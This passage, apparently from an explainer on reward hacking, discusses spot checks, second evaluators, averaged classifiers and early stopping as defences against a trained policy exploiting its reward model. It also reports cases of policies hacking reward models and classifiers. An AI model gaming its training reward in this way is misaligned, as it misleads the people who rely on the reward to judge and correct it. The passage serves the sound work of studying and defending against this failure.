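A few such checks may be enough. Suppose a careful examination always exposes the trick, and someone examines 20 approved attempts from the first batch and 20 more after each round. By round 3, when only 3% of attempts use the trick, there is a 91% chance that the examiner will have found at least one that does.

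A second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes and stays out of training. In the RLHF experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, the larger reward model's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16, exposing the policy's hacking of the smaller one. But a policy trained on the larger model for long enough could hack that model too, so the paper did not use it as an upper limit.

Averaging several classifiers, as *EvIL* does, reduces only the errors that are independent between them. With four classifiers, the most overrated of the 1,000 useless poses in the earlier example would receive a reward of about 0.8 per step instead of 1.6. However, classifiers trained on the same 20 approvals learn the same coincidences from them, so all four would reward the arm's shadow on the shelf.

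Stopping training early limits how far any of these errors can shift the policy. The slide-making model was still usable at 200 steps, and the study by Gao and colleagues found that true performance declined only after the policy had moved some distance from the original model. It is hard to know when to stop, though. Approval keeps climbing in the trick example, so the decision must be based on the careful checks rather than the verdicts used for training.
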